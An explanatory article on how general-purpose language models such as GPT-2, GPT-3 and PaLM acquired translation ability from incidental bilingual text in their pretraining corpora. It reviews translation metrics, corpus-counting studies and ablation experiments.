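# How incidental bilingual data produces translation ability in general-purpose language models

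## Why translation by general-purpose language models was a surprise

For decades, engineers built machine translation systems, which automatically translate text from one human language into another, using data and models specific to that task. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, instead train them to predict how a text continues, using an enormous mixed body of text, mostly from the web. Nobody set out to teach the early models to translate, but they could do it, though badly. Later models translated better than most systems built for the purpose. Researchers eventually traced much of the early models' ability to translations that had gone unnoticed in the training text.

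### Two ways of training

A conventional neural translation system learns from parallel text, which is text that appears with its translation in another language. Parliaments, international organisations and film subtitlers produce a great deal of it. Engineers split it into translation pairs, each a sentence and its translation, and typically train on millions of them. To translate from French to English, for example, the network takes a French sentence and assigns probabilities to possible English words. Training adjusts the network's parameters (its internal numbers) so that the human translation becomes more probable. This is supervised learning, in which the task is fixed in advance and every input comes with a right answer.

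Many languages have little parallel text, so a smaller group of researchers worked on unsupervised translation, which uses only monolingual text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes the usual method as pretraining on one dataset per language combined with back-translation. For example, the system translates real French sentences into rough English, then trains to turn that English back into the original French. This requires no human translations, but translation is still the goal, and the researchers choose the two languages and build the loop that connects them.

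A language model starts from a pretraining corpus, the large body of text on which it first learns to predict. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network learns to predict each token from the ones before it. In 2019 Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, introduced OpenAI's model GPT-2 and wrote the objective in its standard form, where s₁ to sₙ are the tokens of a text x:

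p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Training raises this probability for the texts in the corpus. The usual measure of success is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token (or per word), and lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options each time. On the Penn Treebank, an old collection of English text, GPT-2 reached 35.8 and its successor GPT-3 reached 20.5.

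The formula doesn't refer to translation, but Radford and colleagues had an argument for why such a model might pick up tasks. A translation example can be written as a sequence: an instruction to translate into French, an English text, a French text. To predict the French text well, a model has to translate. The supervised objective is the language-modelling objective on a subset of the tokens, so a model that perfectly minimises the language-modelling objective also minimises the supervised one. It was still unclear whether real training on messy web pages would get close to that minimum, and they called their expectation a speculation. They also knew of a small precedent, a model for writing Wikipedia articles that had learned to translate names between languages.

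Such a model only continues text, so the user has to write a prompt whose natural continuation is the translation. A zero-shot prompt contains only the request and the sentence to translate. A few-shot prompt also includes a few example sentences with their translations, and a one-shot prompt includes exactly one such example. None of these methods changes the model's parameters.

### Scoring a translation

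Most of the early evidence consists of BLEU scores, which measure how closely a machine translation matches a human reference translation. For runs of one, two, three and four words, BLEU takes the share of the machine's runs that also occur in the reference, counting each run at most as many times as it appears there. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, multiplied by a penalty of exp(1 − r/c) if the output is shorter than the reference, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output. Researchers usually report it on a scale from 0 to 100.

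Take the French sentence "Le ministre n'a pas signé l'accord vendredi", with the reference "The minister did not sign the agreement on Friday". Here are two possible outputs, ignoring capitals and punctuation:

| Output | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | Length penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The minister did sign the agreement on Friday | 8/8 | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 0.88 | 61 |
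| The minister didn't sign the deal on Friday | 6/8 | 3/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0.88 | 0 |

The first output reverses the meaning and scores 61. The second is a good translation but scores zero because it shares no run of three words with the reference. Actual evaluations pool the counts over a whole test set, so zeros like this disappear, and BLEU separates bad systems from decent ones fairly well. That was good enough for models that scored 5 or 11. BLEU becomes less reliable as translations improve, a problem that *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes for overlap scores generally.

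A related score, chrF, counts runs of characters instead of words and gives more weight to how much of the reference the output covers. It would give "didn't" some credit for resembling "did not", but it would still score the wrong sentence in the table higher. COMET, the best-known learned metric, is a neural network trained on human quality ratings to predict how a human judge would rate a translation. Some versions don't need a reference.

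Learned metrics have not made the older ones obsolete. *Hy-MT3* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team, reproduces a comparison of automatic scores with human judgements from the 2026 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Average agreement was 0.736 for the 2022 version of COMET, a learned metric, and 0.746 for the older chrF, where 1 would be perfect. Large language models acting as judges reached about 0.83. On the deliberately hard examples that Zouhar and colleagues collected, a reference-free version of COMET ranked the human translations below the output of all 29 machine systems, while human annotators ranked them first.

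### GPT-2 and ten megabytes of French

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a corpus of about 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes. To build it, Radford and colleagues collected pages from links that users of the forum Reddit had posted and that had earned at least three points from other users, then removed the pages that were not in English. GPT-2 could therefore be expected to fail a test of French translation.

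"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" tested GPT-2 on the WMT 2014 English–French test set. The prompt contained example pairs, each written as an English sentence, an equals sign and a French sentence, and ended with a new English sentence and an equals sign. The first sentence the model generated counted as its translation. The paper calls this zero-shot because the model was not retrained, but today it would be called few-shot. GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU translating into French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its entry in an automatically built dictionary. It scored 11.5 translating into English, which was better than several of the early unsupervised translation systems but far below the best of them, at 33.5.

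Both scores are too low for usable translation. Some of the 11.5 may not have required much French, since names and numbers carry over and the two languages share a lot of vocabulary. Radford and colleagues attributed the better result into English to the model's strong command of English. Even so, they called the performance surprising, and they ran a language detector over WebText to check that their filter had worked. They found about 10 megabytes of French, which is one part in 4,000 of the corpus and roughly 500 times less than the amount of French text commonly used in unsupervised translation systems.

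The researchers expected language models to pick up tasks from examples in ordinary text, but they were surprised to see translation from a corpus they had just stripped of non-English pages. They also printed a clue to how the model learned it, a handful of passages from WebText in which French and English appear side by side. In one, a speaker says "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" and the English follows in square brackets. In another, a news report quotes a Canadian candidate's French post and introduces the English with "which translates as".

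Their filter worked on whole pages, and these passages come from English pages. The French that remained is probably unusual, because a writer has quoted it for English readers and often explains it in the same passage. Ten megabytes of it could be more useful for learning to translate than ten megabytes of French newspapers. But a handful of examples is too few to show how common such passages were, or whether the model relied on them.

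### GPT-3 and the gap between directions

For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI stopped filtering by language and screened most of the web text only for quality. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters against GPT-2's 1.5 billion, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* explains that the extra capacity made room for more languages. By word count, the corpus was 93% English and 7% other languages. A breakdown in *Beyond English* (2025) puts French at 1.8%, German at 1.5% and Romanian at 0.16%. The French share was about 3.6 billion tokens, over a thousand times what the detector had found in WebText.

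The presence of French no longer needs an explanation, although *On the Multilingual Capabilities of Very Large-Scale English Language Models* (2021) notes that one would intuitively expect such amounts of text to be too small for a high-quality model of these languages. The translation scores still need explaining, because nobody had added parallel text or a translation objective. The table gives GPT-3's BLEU scores with zero, one and 64 examples in the prompt, next to the best unsupervised and supervised results that the OpenAI researchers listed.

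| | English→French | French→English | English→German | German→English | English→Romanian | Romanian→English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, zero-shot | 25.2 | 21.2 | 24.6 | 27.2 | 14.1 | 19.9 |
| GPT-3, one-shot | 28.3 | 33.7 | 26.2 | 30.4 | 20.6 | 38.6 |
| GPT-3, few-shot | 32.6 | 39.2 | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.0 | 39.5 |
| Best unsupervised | 37.5 | 34.9 | 29.8 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 33.1 |
| Best supervised | 45.6 | 35.0 | 41.2 | 40.2 | 38.5 | 39.9 |

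With 64 examples, GPT-3 beat the unsupervised systems in all three directions into English and came close to or passed the supervised ones. "Close to" is the safer reading, because the researchers doubted that the supervised French and German figures were the true state of the art. The comparison with unsupervised systems is not quite fair either, since those systems used no translation pairs and GPT-3 had up to 64 in its prompt. But 64 pairs fill only a page or two, which is too little text to learn Romanian from. A single example raised the Romanian→English score from 19.9 to 38.6, so the model must already have had most of what it needed.

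GPT-3 translated less well out of English than into it. The few-shot gap between the two directions is 6.6 BLEU points for French, 10.9 for German and 18.5 for Romanian. BLEU scores in different target languages are not strictly comparable, because a language with more word endings offers more ways to miss a match, but the supervised systems provide a rough control. They scored about the same in both directions for German and Romanian, and better out of English for French, so the skew comes from GPT-3 and not from the test sets. Zero-shot French is an exception, because GPT-3 also did better out of English there. The researchers took the general pattern as a sign of GPT-3's strength in English. They suggested that the tokenizer, which was reused from GPT-2 and designed around English text, also contributed to the Romanian gap, but they did not test this.

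OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and translation also improved smoothly with size for every language pair and every kind of prompt.

### Where language models stand now

General-purpose models now lead the field. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best system overall, winning nine language pairs. A year later Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won 14. In that round, human annotators compared systems on texts chosen to be difficult, and the human reference translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). One specialised system came first on automatic scores in all but one pair but fell well behind the leaders when people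 judged it, so automatic rankings deserve some suspicion.

Subject to that caution, the Hunyuan team's automatic scores on most of the WMT 2026 test set also favour general-purpose models. On a 100-point scale, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude-Opus-5.5 scored about 89, while Microsoft's translation service scored 67. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored highest, at 93, but it was also one of the two judges. A second scoring method with a different judge narrowed the differences but still left the general models well ahead of Microsoft's service. Specialised models still compete on cost. Tencent's own *Hy-MT3* scored 86 while using only 3 billion parameters at a time.

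Language models still make translation mistakes, some of them odd. Both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol used the feminine word for nurse when translating "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" into Czech, although the sentence implies that the nurses are men. Zouhar and colleagues collected 3,456 examples of this kind, accepting only those that at least eight of ten systems got wrong. On a still harder subset, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about 40% and Google Translate 1 to 4%. Because the examples were selected to make systems fail, these rates are a poor guide to performance on ordinary text.

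This progress does not explain how general-purpose models first learned to translate. It may even obscure the answer, because developers who know that their models translate can now add parallel text on purpose, so the early models are clearer evidence. They may have learned from translations scattered through the corpus, like the glossed quotations in WebText. Or they may have needed no translations, because learning to predict English and French separately was enough for the two to connect inside the network. Unsupervised systems had shown that translation was possible without paired text, but those systems were built for the task. The GPT-3 researchers observed that their corpus mixed languages at the level of words, sentences and documents, which is compatible with either explanation. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, a study of Google's language model PaLM, Briakou, Cherry and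 Foster (2023) asked, "where do these translation capabilities come from?"

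## What incidental bilingual text is and how it is counted

Briakou and colleagues searched PaLM's pretraining corpus for incidental bilingualism, which means text in two languages that enters a single training example without anyone intending it. The two languages must share an example because a French sentence can help a model predict its English translation only if both are in the same example. A corpus of a million French pages and a million English pages therefore has none unless some of the pages contain both languages.

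### Kinds of bilingual text

The clearest kind of incidental bilingual text is a full translation. PaLM's corpus contains the abstract of a mathematics paper that begins "In 1910 E. Cartan constructed the canonical frame" and, three sentences later, starts again in French with "En 1910 E. Cartan a construit un repère canonique".

Many translations are shorter than a sentence. A word gloss is a word or phrase with its equivalent in another language next to it, usually in brackets. *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an English page on the Chinese spring festival, which lists "Putting up Spring Couplet (贴春联)" among the customs.

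Other passages connect the two languages without translating. In one of PaLM's training texts, a literary critic explains in English that a character no longer believes in angels who intervene in human affairs, then quotes a related French passage from the novel. In another, members of a language forum discuss whether "désorganisé" makes a person sound permanently chaotic.

Code-switching text mixes two languages on a related subject. For example, a player asks in French on a gaming forum why some of a game's video scenes won't play. Someone replies in English, saying they understand French "only a bit", and the two continue the conversation, each in their own language.

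Some pages are bilingual only because they contain a name or reference in another language, such as an English history of mechanics that cites Lagrange's "Essai sur le problème des trois corps" in French. Others contain unrelated passages in two languages, such as a French biography of Picasso followed by an English passage about someone's post-holiday discussions.

Researchers use different names for these kinds, which matters when comparing their counts. Wang and colleagues use "code-switching" for nearly all of them, including full translations, while Briakou and colleagues use it only for conversations like the one on the gaming forum.

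### Searching 780 billion tokens

PaLM's corpus was half social media conversations and about a quarter web pages. Books, source code, Wikipedia and news made up the rest. The corpus was too large to read at 780 billion tokens, so Briakou and colleagues alternated between automatic searches and reading small samples by hand.

PaLM trained on examples of exactly 2,048 tokens, which Google made by joining short documents and cutting up long ones, with a special token at each boundary between documents. The researchers split the examples at these boundaries and used the resulting pieces, which they called instances, as the unit to count. Each instance is either a whole document or a fragment of one. If a long document gives a text in English and later repeats it in French, the two versions may end up in different instances, and then the pair isn't counted. This is deliberate, because the two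 versions would not have been in the same training example either.

Next, a small neural network called CMX labelled every token with a language. An instance counted as bilingual if it had an unbroken run of at least ten English tokens and another of at least five tokens in one of 44 other languages. The English threshold was higher because CMX tends to label too much text as English. For Chinese, Japanese and Korean, the program counted characters instead of tokens. It rejected instances in which more than a tenth of the tokens had no language that CMX could identify, which removed much of the non-linguistic material. About 1.4% of PaLM's instances were bilingual.

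The researchers then read 100 of the English–French instances. Twenty contained translations, and another 20 contained related text that was not a translation, such as paraphrases and summaries. References accounted for 21 and code-switching conversations for 10. In 24, the text in one language was unrelated to the text in the other. The remaining five were errors, mostly instances that were bilingual in a different pair of languages.

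Since a fifth of the sample contained translations, it was worth building a program to find them all. It split each bilingual instance into sentences and sorted them by language. A second neural network, LaBSE, then turned every sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers. LaBSE's developers had trained it so that sentences with the same meaning get vectors pointing in similar directions, whatever the language. The usual measure for two vectors u and v is

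cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|), and cosine distance = 1 − cosine similarity

The distance between two vectors is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. For each sentence in the language with fewer sentences, the program found the closest sentence in the other language and kept the pair if the distance was below 0.6. In the mathematics abstract, the sentence beginning "En 1910" should match the one beginning "In 1910".

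The threshold is looser than it appears. Briakou and colleagues use 0.6 as a maximum distance, but they took the figure from *Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding* (2020), which introduced LaBSE and uses 0.6 as a minimum similarity, chosen by inspecting a sample of pairs by hand. A similarity of 0.6 is a distance of 0.4. A maximum distance of 0.4 would have cut the French pairs in a later quality test from 3.3 million to 1.9 million.

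Several filters removed bad matches that got past LaBSE. Each sentence in a pair had to be 3 to 200 tokens long, and neither could be more than twice as long as the other. The two had to differ by at least a couple of tokens, so that text copied unchanged, such as a slogan, would not count as a translation. A separate language identifier also had to classify them as being in different languages.

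Of PaLM's training instances, 0.34% contained at least one translation pair. Briakou and colleagues report over 30 million pairs in total, although their counts for individual languages add up to about 28 million. French, German and Spanish supplied almost two-thirds of them. All 44 languages had some, with the fewest (5,333) in Gujarati. Most pairs were scattered across paragraphs in no regular pattern. Others came as a block of text followed by its translation, or as alternating sentences, sometimes with labels such as "French:" that the researchers later reused in prompts.

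### Whether the pairs are real translations

A program that matches sentences by similarity could produce millions of pairs that share a topic but aren't translations. A system trained mostly on such pairs would translate badly, so Briakou and colleagues trained conventional French-to-English translation systems from scratch on the mined pairs alone, using various similarity thresholds. For comparison, they trained others on random samples of the same size from the parallel text that WMT provides for training translation systems. The table gives BLEU scores on a test set of Wikipedia sentences.

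| Maximum distance | Number of pairs | Mined from PaLM's corpus | Same number from WMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.1 million | 33.7 | not tested |
| 0.6 | 3.3 million | 37.3 | 38.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 million | 38.4 | 36.5 |

At the threshold of 0.6, the accidental translations were nearly as useful as text that people had collected on purpose. Training on all 40.8 million WMT pairs gave a score of 42.0, so the mined text mainly lacked quantity. This is good evidence that PaLM's corpus contained enough translation to teach a conventional system French, though it doesn't show that PaLM learned from it.

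The scores also suggest that the total of 30 million includes many poor matches. Loosening the threshold to 0.6 increased the mined training set from 1.5 to 3.3 million pairs but made the mined systems 1.1 points worse, while the same increase in WMT data improved the WMT systems by 1.6 points. The larger mined set was still only half the size of the 6.6 million pairs counted for French, perhaps partly because it had a stricter language check.

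### Foreign text in English corpora

A year earlier, in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) had asked a broader question: how much foreign text of any kind was left in corpora described as English. They ran the fastText language classifier over every line of five well-known corpora and the first 50 million documents of a sixth, C4. They counted a line as foreign if the classifier gave a language other than English a confidence above 0.6.

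All six corpora contained some text in other languages. The estimates ranged from about 320,000 tokens in a collection of books to 406 million in C4, even though C4's builders had already used a classifier to remove such text. It made up at most about 1.5% of any corpus, and usually far less. Web text contained more of it than Wikipedia or books, which human editors had already partly filtered.

One of the six was OpenWebText, an open imitation of the corpus behind GPT-2. It contained about 2.5 million tokens of French, or about 15 megabytes at the corpus's average of roughly six bytes per token. This is close to the 10 megabytes that OpenAI's researchers found in the original.

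Blevins and Zettlemoyer also read 200 of the flagged lines from each corpus. In the OpenWebText sample, 175 lines were entirely in a foreign language, four mixed English with another language, and two contained a translation. One translation they found was a dictionary entry giving a Japanese word, its pronunciation and "college". The classifier made many mistakes, especially on text that didn't come from the web. In a corpus of stories, 55 of the 200 lines flagged as foreign were English, often dialogue in non-standard spelling, and 22 contained no language at all.

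Counting by line hides translations, so two in 200 lines may be an undercount. If a French paragraph is followed by its English translation on a new line, the first line counts as purely foreign and the second as English. A mostly English line with a short French quotation would probably count as English too, and GPT-2's corpus contained several such lines.

The leaked text seemed to improve the models' performance in other languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested three models trained on these corpora, BERT, RoBERTa and T5, on labelling nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in about 50 languages. RoBERTa tended to do better in languages that were more common in its training text, with a rank correlation of 0.59 for the smaller version and 0.67 for the larger (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). A language's similarity to English predicted the results less well. The correlation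 was weaker for BERT and much weaker for T5, possibly because both replaced many characters from non-Latin scripts with a placeholder, which made the text unreadable. None of these tests involved translation, and the researchers did not retrain any model without the non-English text, so the evidence that this text caused the better results is suggestive at best.

Some researchers have doubted that anyone could train a truly monolingual model at scale, though small corpora are easier to keep clean. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) describes a check of 5,000 lines per language from the corpora used to train a family of single-language models. For the nine main languages, at most 0.1% of lines were confidently identified as English, which comes to about one megabyte in the largest corpora. The figure was 1.5% for Swahili, whose text came from noisier websites.

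### Word glosses in Chinese and English text

LaBSE compares whole sentences, so the search of PaLM's corpus could not find word glosses. In *The Reasonableness Behind Unreasonable Translation Capability of Large Language Model*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2024) included word glosses in their search of three multilingual corpora, mC4, ROOTS and OSCAR. They studied only Chinese and English, whose different scripts make mixing easy to spot.

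Their program searched Chinese documents for stretches of Latin letters and kept those that fastText classified as English with high confidence. A commercial translation system then translated each fragment into Chinese, and the program used BLEU to compare the result with the neighbouring lines of the document. A score above 10, for a fragment of at least five words, meant that the page contained a translation of the whole fragment. Any other score above zero counted as a word-level match, and zero counted as code-switching text. The program found Chinese fragments in English documents by the same method, with the languages swapped.

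In all three corpora, less than 5% of documents contained any of this. The table gives the numbers for mC4.

| | English documents | Chinese documents |
|---|---|---|
| Searched | 192.7 million | 54.5 million |
| Containing a translated sentence | 210,931 | 2,462 |
| Containing a word-level match | 658,643 | 1,972,764 |
| Containing code-switching text | 2,021,502 | 5,086,373 |

In the two languages combined, about 0.09% of documents had a translated sentence and 1.1% had a word-level match, so a search for translated sentences alone would miss more than nine-tenths of the documents with some kind of translation. The classification is rough because BLEU gives low scores to good translations that use different words, so some full translations will have been labeled as word-level matches. But three bilingual annotators checked samples of each kind and agreed with the program's label 87% to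 93% of the time.

How much bilingual text a corpus appears to have also depends on whether names count. Wang and colleagues found Chinese–English mixing in only 0.4% of documents in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational English web pages, but in about half of the documents in a similar Chinese corpus. The Chinese pages were full of English names such as "Microsoft", and only about 1% of their mixed passages were sentences with translations. On the English pages, word glosses were the most common kind of mixed passage, at 43%.

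### FineWeb and the websites behind the translations

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed breakdown for European languages in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*. They searched 60 billion tokens each of English, German, Spanish and French from the FineWeb family of web corpora for documents that mix English with one of the other languages.

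Their first step was a cheap filter. FastText estimated how likely each sentence was to be English or, say, French. Averaging these estimates over the document, with more weight for longer sentences, gave a share p for one language and 1 − p for the other. The program then calculated the entropy of this split:

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is zero if a document is all in one language and highest if it is evenly split between languages. Documents with entropy above 0.1 went on to the next step. With natural logarithms, a document reaches that value when the second language makes up about 2% of it, so a 2,000-word English article with a ten-word French quotation would usually be excluded.

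About 5% of the corpus passed the first filter. Llama 3.3, a large language model from Meta, then removed the documents that weren't actually bilingual and sorted the rest into three groups. Parallel documents contain whole paragraphs with their translations, like an Airbnb listing that describes a Toronto loft in French and then in English. Code-switching documents use both languages on related topics. In the third group, the two languages appear together by accident, as in an English article about forest fires with a French notice about installing Flash Player.

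| | German | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilingual documents, share of corpus | 2.80% | 1.62% | 2.40% |
| Parallel documents, share of bilingual | 10% | 17% | 15% |
| Parallel documents, share of corpus | 0.28% | 0.28% | 0.36% |

The last row is the product of the first two. For French, 240 out of 10,000 documents are bilingual, and 15% of those, or 36, are parallel.

Shao and colleagues also examined where the English–French documents came from, using the 50 most common websites. About 35% of the parallel text came from academic sites, especially doctoral theses with abstracts in two languages. Online dictionaries such as Reverso and travel sites such as Airbnb supplied about 15% each, and professional sites such as Microsoft's technical documentation about 8%. Code-switching text came more often from sites where ordinary users write, such as Pinterest, discussion forums and Amazon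 reviews. Much of the parallel text was therefore written carefully by people who needed to reach readers in both languages, which may help explain why the pairs from PaLM's corpus were good enough to train a translator.

The shares of 0.28% to 0.36% are close to PaLM's 0.34% mostly by coincidence. PaLM's figure covers 44 languages. French accounts for about 23% of the instances with translations, so English–French translation appears in only about 0.08% of PaLM's instances, less than a quarter of the FineWeb share. That gap is not surprising, because the FineWeb sample has as much French as English, while PaLM's corpus was overwhelmingly English. The units also differ, since one long web page can make several instances. The criteria differ too: Briakou and colleagues counted any instance with a single matched sentence, whereas Shao and colleagues required systematic translation of paragraphs.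 The two studies still support a rough magnitude of a few documents in a thousand.

The counts for the other categories are closer than they appear. Code-switching text makes up 73% of the bilingual French documents in FineWeb but only 10% of the hand-checked PaLM sample, partly because Shao and colleagues count foreign quotations and terminology as code-switching. Adding the references and the related-but-not-translated text to PaLM's 10% brings it to 51%.

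### Languages with more text have more translations

Briakou and colleagues found that the number of monolingual instances in a language roughly predicts the number of translation instances. Across 44 languages, the correlation between the two counts was r = 0.938, where 1 would mean that the points fell exactly on a straight line. The correlation between monolingual instances and bilingual instances of all kinds was 0.944.

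The published correlation matches a calculation on the logarithms of the counts, so the amount of monolingual text in a language predicts the number of instances with translations only to within a multiplicative factor. Serbian and Indonesian had similar amounts of monolingual text (8.1 and 9.3 million instances), but Indonesian had 211,183 instances with translations and Serbian had 17,333. Greek had three times as many translated instances as Serbian, with less than a sixth of the monolingual text. Even a relationship this loose produces a high correlation when the languages range from 130,000 monolingual instances for Lao to 110 million for French.

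Even so, the correlation makes it much harder to find out where the ability to translate comes from. Language models translate French better than Romanian, but they are trained on more French text and usually on more French translations too, so comparing languages can't show which of the two explains the difference. The same problem affects the finding that RoBERTa did better in languages with more text leaked into its corpus. Separating the two effects requires an ablation, an experiment that removes the translations and keeps the other text.

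### Why the counts are too low

Briakou and colleagues describe their 0.34% as a lower bound, mainly because their method misses some translations. They counted only translations to or from English, so a page in Spanish and Portuguese contributes nothing. They covered 44 languages, and CMX can't reliably handle a page with three languages. Their method also couldn't detect word glosses. The other studies have similar gaps. Fu and colleagues covered a single language pair and compared each fragment only with the adjacent lines, and the entropy filter on FineWeb dropped documents with only a little of a second language.

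The counts are called a lower bound because their scope is limited, but the bound isn't guaranteed, since false matches push the counts up. In PaLM's corpus, the program found a translation pair in 29% of the English–French bilingual instances, while people had found translations in 20 of the 100 they read. The sample is small enough that chance could explain the difference, but the program may also have accepted some paraphrases as translations. The stricter LaBSE threshold would also lower the count. The claim that the corpora contain more bilingual text than anyone has counted is safer than the claim that every counted item is real.

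The largest omission is translations on separate pages. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) matched sentences across an entire web crawl of 90 languages and found that 9.4% of distinct English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had a translation elsewhere in the crawl. Many of these probably came from older translation software, since sentences that exist in many languages tend to be translated badly. *Copy First, Translate Later* (Körner, Matveev and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on nine languages without adding parallel text, and ran a similar but smaller search on the stretches of training text between saved versions of the model. The share of matching sentences ranged from 0.24% for Chinese and Indonesian to 1.61% for English and Spanish, and stayed steady throughout training.

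These matches fall outside the definition of incidental bilingualism because the two sentences usually appear in different training examples, with nothing to indicate that they belong together. A model can't use one to predict the other directly. But it learns from both, and if it represents similar content in similar ways, training on descriptions of the same things in two languages might still help it connect the languages.

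## What happens when translated text is removed

Counts show that translated text was in PaLM's corpus, but not that PaLM learned to translate from it. Even within a single model, such counts predict learning poorly. Körner and colleagues recorded when their nine-language model first translated each word pair correctly. They compared that timing with how often the two words had appeared by then, separately and within 150 characters of each other. Together, these counts explained only 8.7% of the variation in timing.

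Finding the cause takes an ablation, in which researchers train one model with the translated text and another without it. What they can conclude depends on which of three claims they are testing:

- Translated text contributes to the ability if a model translates worse without it.
- It is sufficient if a model can learn to translate from it and monolingual text, with no other bilingual text.
- It is necessary if a model that never sees any cannot learn to translate.

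Researchers can test whether translated text contributes to translation ability by removing it from the training data, and whether it is sufficient by adding only that text back. Testing whether it is necessary is much harder, because the corpus must contain no translations at all.

### Removing translations from PaLM's corpus

PaLM has 540 billion parameters. Instead of retraining it, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They divided the corpus into four groups and packed each group separately into examples of 2,048 tokens:

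- English text, 84.4% of examples
- text in the 44 other languages, 14.1%
- bilingual text with no detected translation, 1.0%
- text with at least one detected translation pair, 0.5%

Each model was trained on 51.2 million examples, or about 105 billion tokens. For the models trained on all four groups, about 550 million of those tokens came from the translation group.

The researchers then replaced the translation examples with other bilingual text, then all the bilingual text with monolingual text in languages other than English, and finally all the non-English text with English, keeping the total constant. The first step therefore tests the effect of replacing translations with other bilingual text, rather than simply removing them. It also removes whole passages, including any untranslated text around a translation pair.

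The table gives average scores for the four languages with the most text (French, German, Spanish and Italian). The last column is the share of the score that the model lost in the first step. For example, (12.5 − 5.1) / 12.5 = 59%.

| | All data | No translations | No bilingual text | English only | Loss without translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into English, BLEU | | | | | |
| 1B, zero-shot | 12.5 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 59% |
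| 1B, five examples | 14.8 | 8.9 | 6.1 | unreliable | 40% |
| 8B, zero-shot | 24.0 | 22.2 | 22.4 | 17.3 | 7.5% |
| 8B, five examples | 30.4 | 27.4 | 25.9 | unreliable | 10% |
| Out of English, chrF | | | | | |
| 1B, five examples | 30.9 | 18.7 | 15.8 | 8.0 | 39% |
| 8B, five examples | 47.7 | 44.7 | 40.7 | 25.8 | 6% |

Translated text made up half a percent of the 1B model's training text, but removing it cut the zero-shot score into English by more than half. Five examples in the prompt didn't make up for the missing translations. Removing the rest of the bilingual text, which was about twice as plentiful, lowered the scores by another 1.2 points zero-shot and 2.8 points with five examples. The 8B model's scores fell much less when the translated text was removed. The table omits zero-shot scores out of English because they were low whatever the training data, probably because the models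 often answered in the wrong language.

The two cells are unreliable because of an apparent error in the published results. For five-shot translation into English, the paper gives the same scores for the models without bilingual text and the English-only models, at both sizes and across many languages. Separately trained models would not match like this, so one column is probably a copy of the other.

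In the per-language results, the English-only 8B model scored 1.0 on Ukrainian zero-shot but supposedly reached 23.7 with five examples, almost as high as the 24.6 of the model trained on everything. Five examples can't teach a model Ukrainian, so the five-shot scores listed for English-only training almost certainly belong to the models that had read Ukrainian but no bilingual text. The paper's five-shot figure of 25.9 BLEU for English-only training is therefore best ignored, but the zero-shot figure of 17.3 doesn't have this problem.

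### Removing bilingual documents and restoring some of them

Shao and colleagues also restored some of the removed text. They trained 12 models with 1.35 billion parameters from scratch, each for about 143 billion tokens, on equal amounts of English and either German, Spanish or French. For each language pair, they used four versions of the corpus: the full version, one with no bilingual documents, one with only the parallel documents restored, and one with only the code-switching documents restored. They tested the models with five examples in the prompt. The table gives BLEU scores.

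| | All data | No bilingual documents | Parallel restored | Code-switching restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English→German | 16.2 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 4.6 |
| German→English | 24.6 | 14.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| English→Spanish | 17.7 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 11.4 |
| Spanish→English | 21.4 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 16.0 |
| English→French | 25.4 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| French→English | 28.6 | 15.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |
| Average, as published | 22.3 | 9.8 | 20.2 | 12.4 |
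| Average, recalculated | 22.3 | 10.3 | 21.2 | 13.8 |

Three of the published averages don't match the rows above them, but correcting them changes the results little. With the corrected averages, removing the bilingual documents lowered the average score by 54% instead of the published 56%, and restoring the parallel documents brought it back to 95% of the original instead of 91%.

Parallel documents made up about 0.3% of the corpus, so this is good evidence that translated text is sufficient in the sense above. The model still needed a large amount of ordinary text in both languages. Code-switching documents were several times more common, but restoring them closed only 29% of the gap. The improvement was confined to Spanish and French, and German scores hardly changed.

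Models trained without the removed pages were mostly no worse at tasks other than translation, although many of those pages came from doctoral theses and technical documentation and might have been valuable for other reasons. On XQuAD, a test in which the model reads a passage in one language and answers a question in another, the share of exact answers fell from 30.4% to 27.5%. On MLQA, where the answer is in the same language as the passage, it rose from 21.7% to 23.2%. Most scores on reasoning and comprehension tests in a single language changed by a point or two, but two of the French scores changed by almost five points, one up and one down.

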